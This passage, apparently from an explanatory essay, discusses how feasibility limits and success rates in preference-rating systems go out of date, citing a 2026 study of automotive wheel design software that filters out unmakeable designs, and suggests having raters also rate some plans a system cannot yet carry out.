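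Success rates also go out of date, but a developer can easily find and replace them, unlike the doubts about feasibility hidden in old votes. Recording why each limit exists would help. The developer should retest anything the system was unable to do, but leave prohibitions in place unless the people who set them change their minds.

Filtering out impossible options can make it harder to notice that a limit is outdated. *Learning Feasibility-Aware Latent Spaces for Preference-Based Exploration of Procedural Automotive Wheel Designs* (2026) describes design software that shows users fewer wheels that nobody could make or use. This saves users effort, but the researchers warn that it may also exclude valuable unconventional designs. If a new manufacturing method later made the excluded designs possible, the developer would have no ratings of them.

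Raters should therefore rate the worth of some plans that the system cannot yet carry out. If these made up one plan in ten, the developer would have 10% fewer ratings to use today, but would already know how much people wanted a full repair when a system became able to do one.
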